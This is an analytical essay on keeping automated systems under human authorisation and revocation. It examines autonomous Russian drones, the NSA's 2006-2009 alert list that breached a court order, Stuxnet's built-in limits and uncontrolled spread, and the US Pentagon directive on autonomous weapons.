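Reports differ slightly on the hardware. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, which draws on the Ukrainian press, identified the computer in an antenna-less Molniya in early July as a FlyCore FC-202, not an Nvidia module. The Russians may have been testing more than one version, or somebody may have misidentified a board.

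As Mediafax explains, leaving out the antenna means that the enemy has no link to jam and cannot detect the drone by its control signals. But it also means that the drone has no lost-link routine and that nobody can revoke its permission to attack after launch.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that commanders need reliable ways to intervene in such weapons and deactivate them. Wood's view implies instead that the operators exercised control in advance by choosing the petrol station and the list of objects. Wood's view seems more accurate for Zaporizhzhia. Operators who sent a drone to attack a petrol station in a city had already accepted that it might kill civilians, and they might have used a working link only to steer it round the building to the propane tank.

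A link would matter more if the operators changed their minds, for instance because a ceasefire had begun. Beskrestnov has described another Russian drone that cruises at 260 km/h and has a range of up to 100 km. A drone with that speed and range but no antenna could keep carrying out a cancelled order for up to about 23 minutes before running out of power.

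## The NSA alert list that ran outside its court order

From May 2006 to January 2009, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, breached a court order by comparing a list of telephone numbers every day with bulk records of telephone calls. The agency wrongly believed that it had permission. Software on an office network can keep acting without permission for years if its operators make this mistake, even if they could switch it off at any time.

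### What the court allowed in 2006

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to rule on government requests for surveillance. On 24 May 2006 it let the NSA collect call records in bulk from telephone companies. The records show which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

Nearly all of the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) on the breach that this alone would ordinarily be enough to refuse a request for them. The court had agreed because officials swore that the records were vital to finding terrorists, and because the NSA promised to restrict searches of them tightly.

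The main restriction was a test called "reasonable articulable suspicion" (RAS). Before analysts could search the records with a phone number, the NSA needed facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect that the number was linked to one of the terrorist groups named in the order. Seven officials could approve numbers. If an American used the number, the NSA's lawyers also had to check that the suspicion did not rest solely on speech or other activities protected by the First Amendment.

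The court had given the NSA standing authorisation to search, provided an official first approved each number. The test for approval was not very demanding. The American numbers that the lawyers reviewed almost always qualified because they had been in direct contact with a number already tied to one of the groups, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a sworn statement by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander.

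Each approval still mattered, because analysts used an approved number as a "seed" for contact chaining. The computer found every number in contact with the seed, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those contacts. If each number leads to 50 new ones, three steps from one seed reach 127,550 numbers.

### The alert list, step by step

Before the court's order, the NSA had already developed a program that picked out new call records worth an analyst's attention. It adapted this program to the companies' records in May 2006. The Department of Justice describes how it then worked:

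1. Staff put foreign and domestic numbers of interest to counterterrorism analysts on the alert list. Most of these numbers did not have RAS approval.
2. As new records came in from the companies, the software compared them with the whole list.
3. If a listed foreign number had been in contact with an American number, or a listed American number with a foreign one, the software alerted counterterrorism staff.
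4. If the listed number had approval, the software could automatically start chaining from it in the stored records.
5. If the number had no approval, a shift coordinator decided whether it met the test. Until then nobody was supposed to chain from it in the companies' records, though the software could still chain from it in other NSA collections that the order did not cover.

Suppose an analyst listed a foreign number because a suspect's cousin had once used it, nobody assessed the number, and it then called a dentist in Ohio. The order did not allow the NSA to search the records with that number, so nobody there should have learned of the call from those records. Through the alert list, the shift coordinator would still have learned that the number had been in contact with someone in the United States. The software hid the American number from the analyst until January 2008, but showed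 it after that.

On 15 January 2009 the alert list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or about 11%, had approval. Alexander told the court that no intelligence report had come from chaining on an unapproved number. However, in one case the forbidden comparison drew attention to an unapproved number by producing an alert. A supervisor then approved the number, and chaining on it led to a report that gave the FBI 11 new numbers.

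The software worked as NSA staff had configured it, but the configuration went beyond what the court had authorised. Staff had divided the list into an approved part and an unapproved part, and had set the software to compare both with incoming records but to chain automatically only from the approved part.

### What the NSA told the court

On 25 May 2006, the day after the court's order, NSA staff asked the agency's lawyers to comment on draft procedures for the new records, and a lawyer sent back an approved version within four hours. The procedures made clear that the software would compare incoming records with the alert list, but did not expressly state that the list contained unapproved numbers. The lawyer added a reminder that analysts needed reasonable suspicion before searching "the archived data", a phrase from the order.

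NSA staff interpreted "archived data" as they usually did in their other work, to mean records already stored in the database that analysts searched. They therefore did not think the test applied to incoming records.

In August another NSA lawyer drafted the agency's first report to the court and emailed it to colleagues, asking them to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". The draft stated that a foreign number went on the alert list only if it met the test. Nobody corrected this, and the NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report up to December 2008.

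The lawyer may have been describing a different list. In its review of the programme, the NSA (2009) notes that his account matched a similar process in an older programme, whose name the government has redacted. The older programme was probably the NSA's collection of internet records, where the alert list did contain only approved entries.

The reports also gave the wrong size for the list. In December 2008 the NSA told the court that the list held 27,090 numbers. That figure was the count of approved entries in a separate database, the station table, where the NSA recorded each decision to approve or reject a number. So the court believed it was overseeing a list of about 27,000 approved numbers, when the real list had fewer than 2,000 approved ones.

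The court could have changed or ended its permission whenever the NSA applied to renew it, and the first renewal came after about three months. But the court depended on the NSA for information about the program. Walton wrote that the false descriptions had kept both the court and the government from correcting daily violations for more than two years.

### How the mistake came to light

On 9 January 2009, Justice Department lawyers at an NSA briefing asked how the alert list worked and noticed that the answer did not match the reports to the court. After the NSA confirmed the details by email, the department notified the court on 15 January. Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the programme, but the records do not show that anyone raised the subject.

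The NSA first tried to repair the list. On 16 January it changed the software to automatically delete matches with unapproved numbers. It then set out to build a list of only approved numbers, but by mistake loaded the whole approved part of the station table, about 27,000 numbers. Roughly 600 of these were American numbers that had never received the required legal review, and 46 of the 600 generated alerts. The agency shut the process down early on 24 January.

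The station table was therefore unreliable. According to the NSA, staff had marked about 3,000 American numbers in all as approved without sending them to the lawyers. Staff had added many of them to the table because the NSA had already reported them to the FBI or the CIA as having ties to terrorism.

On 28 January the court called the matter an apparent "flagrant violation" and asked the government seven questions. It wanted to know who had known about the unapproved numbers, how long the searches had lasted, and why none of the three NSA offices responsible for oversight had found the problem.

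### Analysts who did not know which records they were searching

While investigating, the NSA found more searches that used unapproved numbers. The table combines these searches with cases the government had already reported.

| When | Who or what searched the records | Unapproved numbers used |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 to January 2009 | The alert list | 15,900 on the list in mid-January 2009 |
| May 2006 to February 2009 | A second automatic tool | Not known |
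| Five days in April 2008 | 31 analysts | 2,373 |
| Reported in December 2008 | One analyst without a required software update | 5 |
| December 2008 to January 2009 | Two analysts | 280 |
| November 2008 to January 2009 | Three analysts | 14 |

Documents that a Justice Department official sent to Congress describe the second tool, whose name is redacted (Burton, 2009). When an analyst looked up a phone number, the tool reported how many calls and contacts that number had in several NSA databases, and the dates of its first and last calls. Other programs usually ran the tool in the background. It did not show the contacts' numbers or which databases it had searched, so analysts without permission to use the companies' records unknowingly received information from them.

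The last group of three analysts used two screens, one for the companies' records, which the court's order covered, and one for call records outside the order. Each analyst searched the companies' records thinking they were searching the others, so they could have broken the court's rule even if they knew it perfectly.

The NSA had tried to fix this problem after the searches of April 2008. It suspended the 31 analysts until they had more training, and changed the search tool so that users had to switch on access to the restricted records and acknowledge doing so. Two analysts still made hundreds of improper searches with the new version. Users could easily click past the warning, and the tool did not check whether the number being searched had been approved.

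### Judge Walton's order of 2 March 2009

Walton wrote that the NSA's reading of "archived data" "strains credulity", because he saw no reason for the court to protect records only after they reached a particular database. The NSA decided when and where to store the records, so under its reading it could choose when the rule applied, and compliance would be "merely optional".

Alexander had written that it was unsurprising that the NSA's lawyers approved the alert list, because it resembled procedures they used for other intelligence. Walton answered that, if so, the violation came from a decision to treat these records like any others, not from a misunderstood term. The court had allowed the collection only because the NSA promised to treat the records differently.

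He concluded that the NSA had broken the restrictions so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He then changed the permission in the following ways:

- The NSA could continue to collect records.
- It could no longer search them for intelligence on its own approval, and had to ask the court to authorise searches case by case.
- If it needed immediate access to protect against an imminent threat to human life, it could search first and notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.
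- Technicians could still use the records to check the data and to build and test controls.

This replaced the NSA's standing authorisation with something close to per-action authorisation. The emergency exception made it much more practical than the Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot batteries, which required permission even for self-defence.

Walton let the collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital to national security, but he was not entirely persuaded of its value. In almost three years the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports identifying 2,549 phone numbers, and the government cited three new preliminary investigations as examples of the results. Opening such investigations did not seem very significant to Walton, though he thought finding an unknown terrorist would be immensely valuable. He required the FBI's director to make a fuller case for the programme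 once the NSA had finished reviewing its systems.

The court approved the first batch of numbers under the new arrangement on 17 March 2009. In September it let the NSA approve numbers itself again, ending about six months without that authority.

### A software block on unapproved numbers

Ten days before Walton's order, the NSA had installed a technical control called Emphatic Access Restriction. It blocked all automatic processes from the main database of call records. It also blocked manual searches that started from an unapproved number, so an analyst who looked at the wrong screen could no longer run one.

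The government argued that the court did not need to take further action. Walton disagreed because an earlier software change had failed to prevent hundreds of improper searches. He also cited another surveillance case, in which the NSA had discovered that a filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked in the six months since its site was activated. He wanted evidence that the NSA had tested its new controls and that they worked.

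The new block seems to have helped. The NSA reported that by June, audits of searches since 17 March had found no further breaches. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because analysts were working with court-approved numbers and knew that people were checking their work closely.

The NSA also planned to let a few people bypass the block when a coordinator had approved an urgent number that was not yet on the approved list. This was reasonable if the approval existed, but the software would have to rely on someone's word that it did.

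The block did not cover another database, which held details of individual calls. The NSA's compliance office had never audited this database because it did not know the database existed until January 2009. Later checks found no improper searches there.

This second database was hard to protect because analysts used it to check calls they had found by chaining, so they might legitimately enter a number one or two steps away from an approved seed. A block that accepted only approved numbers would have stopped this work. But an analyst could in theory exceed the court's limit of three steps by running one single-step search after another, so the software needed a record of how the analyst had reached each number. In January the NSA began recording the approved seed that the user claimed as the starting point. Auditors could check this record, but it did not prevent false claims.

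### The internet list and automatic approval

The NSA had been collecting internet records under a separate series of court orders since July 2004. It could search those records only with e-mail addresses that met the same test of reasonable suspicion. The NSA's *Tab 1 to the Declaration of Chief*, a report to the court, explains that the alert list for these records contained only approved addresses. The agency left out approved addresses that belonged to the lowest-priority targets because it had too few analysts to follow them all.

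Each approved address carried a tag in its database record. If new information suggested that the address no longer belonged to one of the terrorist groups, staff changed the tag and took the address off the alert list. This let them revoke permission for one address without stopping the rest of the programme, but somebody had to notice the new information first. The NSA's inspector general had found in 2006 that the telephone programme had no policy for periodically rechecking approved numbers.

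The NSA could treat an address as approved if the court had already authorised surveillance of its user. If the user was American, this approval lapsed with the surveillance order unless officials and lawyers approved the address separately. A foreign address kept its approval after the order expired unless the NSA learned that the original grounds had been wrong.

The software could also approve new addresses. If officials had good evidence that a person was involved in terrorism but could not connect that person to any group the court had named, they could mark the person's foreign address as pending approval until a direct link appeared. When the alert list's daily searches found a pending address in contact with an approved one on the list, the software marked the pending address as approved and added it to the list as a seed for further searches.

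Suppose address A is on the list, and B and C are pending. A writes to B, so the software approves B. The next day B writes to C, and the software approves C, although C has never been in contact with A. No official makes a new decision either time. People have already reviewed B and C, so this is a fairly careful form of standing authorisation. Its weakness was that the software treated any direct contact as the link an address still needed for approval, whether the message contained an attack plan or an advertisement.

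Revocation also becomes harder. If the NSA later discovers that it approved A by mistake, removing A's tag ends searches on A but does not by itself remove B or C. The software did give automatically approved addresses a special tag, so staff could at least find them and review the contact that led to each approval.

The described procedure included this automatic approval, but not the telephone list's use of unapproved numbers. The NSA reported that its unfinished review had found no improper searches of the internet records. After finding the second tool in the telephone programme, it blocked automatic processes from accessing those internet records as a precaution.

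### Misreading, missing gate or indifference?

The NSA's account of a misunderstanding is more believable than Walton allowed, at least for May 2006. He showed that the agency's reading of the order made little sense, but people can sincerely hold a poor reading, especially if it matches how their colleagues use the words. Staff who wanted to evade the rule are unlikely to have sent their procedures to the lawyers, or built software that kept unapproved numbers out of the stored records. Alexander found no sign that anyone had deliberately misled the court, and Walton's order punished no one.

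However, a misunderstanding explains how the false reports began much better than why they continued for the next 32 months. The Department of Justice lists five people who knew, or may have known, in May 2006 that the alert list was mixed, and were on the distribution list for the false reports. Alexander points out that they may not have read them. That is a fair defence of the five, but it means that the NSA repeatedly sent a court the same description without having the people who knew the system check it. Alexander also admitted that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.

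Analysts made improper searches mainly because no technical control blocked unapproved numbers. In September 2006 the inspector general warned that an authorised analyst could search with an unapproved number, by mistake or on purpose. He wanted the NSA to separate the people who approved numbers from those who searched with them, and to compare the search logs regularly with the list of approvals. Managers replied that they had too few experienced analysts to separate the roles, and that they would need to borrow two programmers to compare the logs. According to the director's statement, regular spot checks of searches began only in August 2008.

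Once it was in trouble with the court, the NSA built its software block in about five weeks. It could probably have built one soon after the inspector general's warning, more than two years earlier.

An earlier block might not have stopped the alert list, though. The engineers had already installed a gate between the unapproved numbers and the stored records, because they thought the court's rule first applied there. A stronger gate built in 2006 would probably have gone in the same place. A technical gate enforces its builders' understanding of a rule, so somebody must also check that understanding with the people who made the rule.

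In April 2006, before the first order, the inspector general's office suggested that the order spell out the alert process. If staff had followed this advice, the court would have had to explicitly permit or forbid the comparison with unapproved numbers.

The NSA's failure seems closer to neglect than to indifference, since its lawyers, inspectors and compliance staff all spent time on the programme. From 2006 until January 2008 they met every month to discuss it and other sensitive activities, before managers decided that monthly meetings were no longer necessary. But they concentrated on how analysts searched the stored records and accepted the description of the alert list without checking it. Anyone with access could have exposed the error by counting how many numbers on the alert list had approval.

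## Stuxnet and limits written into the code

The NSA could have switched off its alert list on any day because the software ran on the agency's own computers, but Stuxnet ran on other people's. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, written to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. A security company reported it in June 2010. Journalists and many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged making it. In 2025 CyberScoop still cited only "independent reports" for the attribution. That July, the chairman of a congressional committee opened a hearing on the worm by describing what it had "reportedly" destroyed and named no author, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026).

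The extent of the damage is uncertain too. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems who analysed the worm in his own laboratory, cautions in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers the worm reached, so the replacements could in theory have had another cause.

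### Reports of presidential approval

Almost everything outsiders know about who authorised Stuxnet comes from newspapers quoting unnamed officials. The fullest account appeared in The New York Times in June 2012. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints much of it as a teaching case on the law of war. The Times reported that the operation grew out of a 2006 initiative under President George W. Bush, and that Barack Obama let it continue and then accelerated it. The Washington Post, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012), also reported that the operation went ahead on Obama's secret orders.

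According to the Times, Obama learned in the summer of 2010 that the worm had escaped from Natanz and was copying itself around the world. He said he did not have enough information and ordered the attacks to continue in the meantime. One of his briefers suspected that the Israelis had modified the program, and did not know whether Americans had taken part. If the suspicion was right, the president had authorised an operation whose code a partner could change without telling him.

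Some of the details may be wrong. Langner thinks the officials were eager to take credit. The Times reports that a version released after the escape knocked out almost 1,000 centrifuges, but Albright and colleagues date the loss of about that many to the previous winter. There may have been two such losses, or the officials may have misremembered the order of events. The basic claim that the president approved the operation seems more reliable, partly because US law requires presidential approval for covert action.

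### Three limits on what the worm could do

Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, an antivirus company's analysis from February 2011, describes three features that bounded the worm's action.

The first limit was a check on the target before Stuxnet interfered with any machinery. It checked the model of the controller, the small computer that runs industrial equipment. It also looked for at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland, and the motors had to be running within an expected range of speeds. A cement works would almost certainly have failed this check. A second Iranian plant with the same equipment as Natanz would have passed, because the program checked the type of equipment and not the place. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, therefore goes slightly too far when he claims in Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke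 on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack* that only Natanz could have passed.

Stuxnet also limited its spread by removable drive. Once a drive had infected three computers, the worm deleted its files from the drive. An infection more than 21 days old no longer copied itself to new drives.

Finally, Stuxnet had an end date, 24 June 2012, stored in its settings. When it reached a new computer, it compared that date with the computer's clock and quit if the date had passed. It checked again before copying itself to a drive.

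| Limit | What it restricted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | Sabotage of equipment | Copying to any suitable Windows computer |
| Cap per drive | Each drive, to three computers | The number of drives, and spread over local networks |
| End date | New infections after 24 June 2012 | Code already inside a controller |

The cap slowed the spread but didn't limit the total number of infections. If each newly infected computer infected one clean drive, and each drive infected three more computers, one infected computer would lead to a total of 88,573 infected computers after ten rounds.

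The end date was also a limited safeguard. In Symantec's account it mainly stopped new infections, although Clarke describes it as an instruction to do the job and then commit suicide. Langner found nothing in the worm that could disable code it had already put into a controller, so a controller infected the day before the end date would presumably have stayed infected. The date also relied on the computer's clock, and Clarke mentions that people with pirated software sometimes set their clocks back to keep a trial version running. On a computer whose clock was five years slow, the worm would have kept spreading until June 2017.

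In *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec study, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found that an earlier version was due to stop contacting its makers' servers on 11 January 2009 and to stop infecting computers on 4 July that year. The makers compiled its successor on 22 June, twelve days before the old version expired, and gave the new one an end date almost exactly three years ahead, which looks like a deliberate term. An expiry date forces somebody to decide whether to continue, but with a term that long the makers would seldom have had to.

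### Reaching a copy after its release

An infected computer with an internet connection reported to one of two web addresses, and the makers could send back a new program for it to run. Copies on the same local network compared version numbers, and the older copy replaced itself with the newer. The makers could therefore have changed the worm's settings on these computers. They could probably have removed it too, because it contained an uninstall routine. Symantec did not detect them sending anything.

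Natanz had no internet connection, so an update could get in only if somebody carried it in on a drive or a laptop. It could then spread between the copies of Stuxnet inside. The makers could not count on an update arriving by any particular day, or at all. McDonald and colleagues write that the earlier version was built to act autonomously because it had to work on isolated networks, and that it gave its makers no fine control.

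The controllers were harder still to reach. Langner says that the makers could not call the attack off, because the only remedy was to reload every infected controller from a clean computer, and they would have needed Iranian engineers to do that. So if Obama did debate in 2010 whether to stop, he could choose only whether to release more versions, because he could not revoke the permission that the released copies already had.

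That summer the makers lost even their limited channel. According to Symantec, the two web addresses now led elsewhere, which kept the makers from controlling infected computers. In August Iran's national telecommunications provider also blocked the traffic. These were sensible defences, but they would have blocked a recall order as well as a new attack. The remaining copies kept following their last instructions.

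Symantec found that Stuxnet would not install itself on a computer whose settings contained a particular value, so the worm could be blocked without a communication channel. The value may have been a "do not infect" marker, which the makers may have wanted to protect their own computers. No one else could use the marker until analysts found it.

### 100,000 computers

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, which leaves some 40,000 elsewhere. The count covered only computers that could contact the worm's servers. From 22 August Symantec recorded no new infections in Iran, probably because connections to those servers were blocked. The true total was therefore higher, and Iran's share probably was too.

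The Times blamed the spread on a programming error. It reported that an engineer's computer picked up the worm when it was connected to the centrifuges at Natanz, and later released it when the engineer went on the internet. Langner rejects this because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the code that copied the worm, so it could not have infected the engineer's computer. He thinks contractors who worked at Natanz carried the worm to their other clients on their laptops, and that it then spread through private connections between companies.

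Symantec's evidence fits Langner's version better. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. From there the worm had reached computers in some 1,800 network domains, apparently through organisations that worked together. The recovered samples are only a small part of all copies, but they suggest that the worm spread from the places where its makers had released it and did not need to escape from Natanz first.

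### Was the spread outside its tasking?

Stuxnet had, in effect, standing permission to sabotage equipment that passed the target check and to copy itself to ordinary computers that did not.

Damaging factories outside Iran would, by any account, have exceeded Stuxnet's tasking. No such damage is known, and Clarke says the worm caused none, so the target check seems to have worked.

It is harder to say whether the copying exceeded the worm's tasking, because neither government has published its instructions to the makers. The Times reported that the worm was never supposed to leave the machines at Natanz. Symantec calls the infections elsewhere "collateral damage" and probably unintentional, but adds that the makers may have considered them necessary to reach the target. Langner argues that the makers expected and accepted the spread. The worm sent them the name and address of each computer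 it infected, which helped them track its spread and might have led them to other nuclear sites.

Langner is probably right. The worm had to pass through ordinary computers to reach an isolated plant, so the makers could not have confined it to machines that passed the target check. But each copy already carried a record of earlier infections, so they could have programmed it to stop five steps from the first computer. In the example of one drive per computer, that would have ended the spread at 364 computers. The worm might then have died out before anyone carried it into Natanz, and the makers evidently preferred the risk of infecting too many computers.

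If the Israelis did loosen the limits without American approval, the spread would have been within what Israel had authorised but outside what the United States had. The code would have run as written whether or not both governments had approved it.

Stuxnet also caused harm where it spread without sabotaging anything. Owners had to clean their computers, and until the makers lost their channel to the worm, the makers could run any program on an infected machine with an internet connection. The earlier version made computers crash and restart 20 days after it was installed. The spread also gave strangers a copy to study. Clarke worried that they would alter it and use it, and anyone able to do that could also remove the target check and the end date.

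### Lawyers or secrecy?

Clarke thinks the limits suggest that Americans wrote Stuxnet. He had sat through many meetings in which government lawyers reviewed covert operations, and he says Stuxnet felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it. Such lawyers want to limit an operation's effects to its target. Langner also believes that lawyers advised the makers, but he doesn't explain how he knows.

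But the makers would have wanted much the same limits to keep the operation secret. If the worm had wrecked machinery at a cement works, engineers there would have investigated and might have exposed the operation. Slower copying also made discovery less likely. Langner estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into hiding the attack. The end date is better evidence of legal advice, since by 2012 the makers would have had less to gain from staying hidden, though a careful engineer might have added one without a lawyer's advice.

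Some sources claim instead that the limits failed. A commentary from ABC News (2011) argued that the worm's designers had taken its "collateral damage controls" less seriously than the attack, and that the worm had failed to carry out an instruction to self-destruct in 2009. Clarke also said that the end date had somehow not worked.

The ABC News commentary and Clarke were wrong about the date, at least for the versions that spread widely. Both said the end date had failed before it had arrived, ABC News in January 2011 and Clarke in an interview published by March 2012. The 2009 date fits the earlier version, but Symantec attributes 69% of the infections it traced to a version compiled in March 2010. The end date was too late to contain the worm, which had infected 100,000 computers with almost 21 months still to run. A shorter term would have contained it better, but the makers would then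 have had to get new versions into Natanz more often.

ABC News described the makers' priorities more accurately. They set narrow conditions for when Stuxnet could sabotage machinery, but loose ones for when it could copy itself. This was good enough to protect other people's machinery, but it suggests that the makers cared much less about other people's computers.

It is unsettled whether the law required Stuxnet's makers to limit the worm's effects. D'Ascanio asks students whether the worm respected the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and whether the law of war applied, given that the countries were not openly at war. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons would not have applied, because they exclude cyber capabilities.

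## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The original was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). In January 2023 the department replaced it with a revised version under the same title, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A directive binds the department's own staff, and its leaders can change it without asking Congress. (Since 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War.)

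The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A weapon system that can select and engage targets without further operator action once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. In the Department of Defense's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when sent after one formation but autonomous when sent after any tank of that model, even if its camera and software are the same.

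### What the design must allow

Both versions of the directive require weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate", so the department can accept less supervision for a missile at sea than for a robot in a town. Other requirements are more specific.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
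| Limits on an attack | Finish within the time that commanders and operators intend | Finish within the intended time and area, and within other relevant limits |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | Stop, or get an operator's input before continuing | Stop, or get an operator's input before continuing |
| Switching off | Clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate functions | The same procedures, plus an ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways |
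| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft must not choose new targets | No such clause |

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to search a 10 km square for 20 minutes, and it is still following a truck when the time runs out. Under either version of the directive, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If jamming has cut the link, it must break off. The invented missile battery lacked this kind of expiring permission when the ceasefire began.

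The requirement for a way to deactivate the weapon is weaker than it sounds. Only weapons that the department classes as "operator-supervised" must let an operator end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Other autonomous weapons are allowed to operate where nobody can contact them. A missile that nobody can contact after launch seems unable to meet the 2023 principle on deactivating AI, unless deactivation means taking the remaining missiles out of service.

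Dropping the 2012 clause on lost communications had a limited effect. A drone that chooses new targets when its link fails meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, so it needs whatever approvals apply to those weapons. Even in 2012, designers could ask senior officials to approve a drone that did this. But the old clause forced every designer of a semi-autonomous drone to consider what it would do when somebody jammed it.

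The 2023 version also sets a slightly weaker standard. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, whereas now they must give "sufficient confidence". The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. A weapon that never fired would make no unintended attacks, but it could not carry out the mission. This resembles the always/never problem in nuclear weapons, which must always work when authorised and never detonate otherwise.

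### Who must approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon that falls under no exemption needs the approval of three senior officials, twice:

1. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it.
2. Before the military puts it into use, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman must approve it.

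At the first review, the officials' checklist includes whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check that operators have adequate training, lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They approve a type of weapon for a type of mission, but a commander must still authorise each use. If a later change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings takes the weapon beyond what they approved, it must go through both reviews again.

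Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised defences of bases, ships and other crewed craft against attacks that are very fast or very large, such as Aegis and Patriot;
- operator-supervised defences of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, an exemption added in 2023;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

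The exemptions for supervised defence cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A gun that protects a base by shooting down missiles is therefore exempt from senior review, but one that selects attacking soldiers as targets would need it. This limit protects people less than it appears to, because crewed aircraft are also equipment. Patriot operators killed three airmen whose aircraft they had mistaken for missiles.

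The directive does not cover cyber capabilities such as Stuxnet, mines such as the CAPTOR, or unarmed craft. The 2023 version also excludes anything that is not a weapon system. This exclusion probably matters more now, because much military AI recommends targets to people instead of attacking the targets itself.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Defense News, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. The Patriot operators of 2003 had the same difficulty. A recommendation program can therefore lead to the kind of mistake the directive is meant to prevent, even though it does not need approval from any of the three officials.

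The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not let the Deputy Secretary waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this limit, but another paragraph still requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

### Why no human has to be in the loop

In 2021 a colonel said that the military had no authority to have a human out of the loop because of Defense Department policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

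Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, confirms this from the inside, since he worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. He writes that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and it does not restrict research, experiments or prototypes. Horowitz takes "human judgment" to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, for which somebody is accountable. He illustrates this with several weapons:

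| Weapon | Where he finds human judgment | What the weapon then does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a gun that defends ships | An operator switches on its automatic mode during a large attack | Fires at incoming threats |
| A future air-to-air missile with AI | A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile | Looks for a target and destroys it, with no way to call it back |
| A future uncrewed aircraft | A commander sends it on a mission against enemy bombers | Finds the bombers and launches missiles at them |

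The person in the first row knows that an attack is under way. The commander in the last row may know only the type of target and the area, perhaps hours in advance. Horowitz counts both as human judgment, which fairly describes who is responsible and resembles Wood's view of control. But we can infer little from it about how likely the weapon is to hit the wrong aircraft, or whether anyone could stop it. Horowitz partly accepts this. He expects autonomous weapons to work best where there is little to confuse them, and thinks an autonomous tank would need much more human oversight.

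He also explains why the US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer. In his view, it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided missiles lack. That is true of missiles that home in on a target by themselves. But it is possible to demand more supervision of new weapons than of old ones, as campaigners do.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, also argues for human judgment, drawing on a 27-hour firefight his Army Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. He concedes in the title that people make mistakes too.

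Pentagon statements have prolonged the confusion over whether the directive requires a human in the loop. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes an official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe how the military uses AI now, but the directive does not require it.

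Nuclear weapons are the exception. Horowitz quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. Congress put a similar principle into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out such decisions. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. Its phrase about human actions covers executing a decision, while the Review also covers the information behind it. The phrase would therefore not cover a false warning like the one Petrov doubted in 1983, which would reach a president before any decision had been made.

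### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The memorandum contains few instructions about the new text, except that AI systems must respect the chain of command and fit its general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllable" here means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action.

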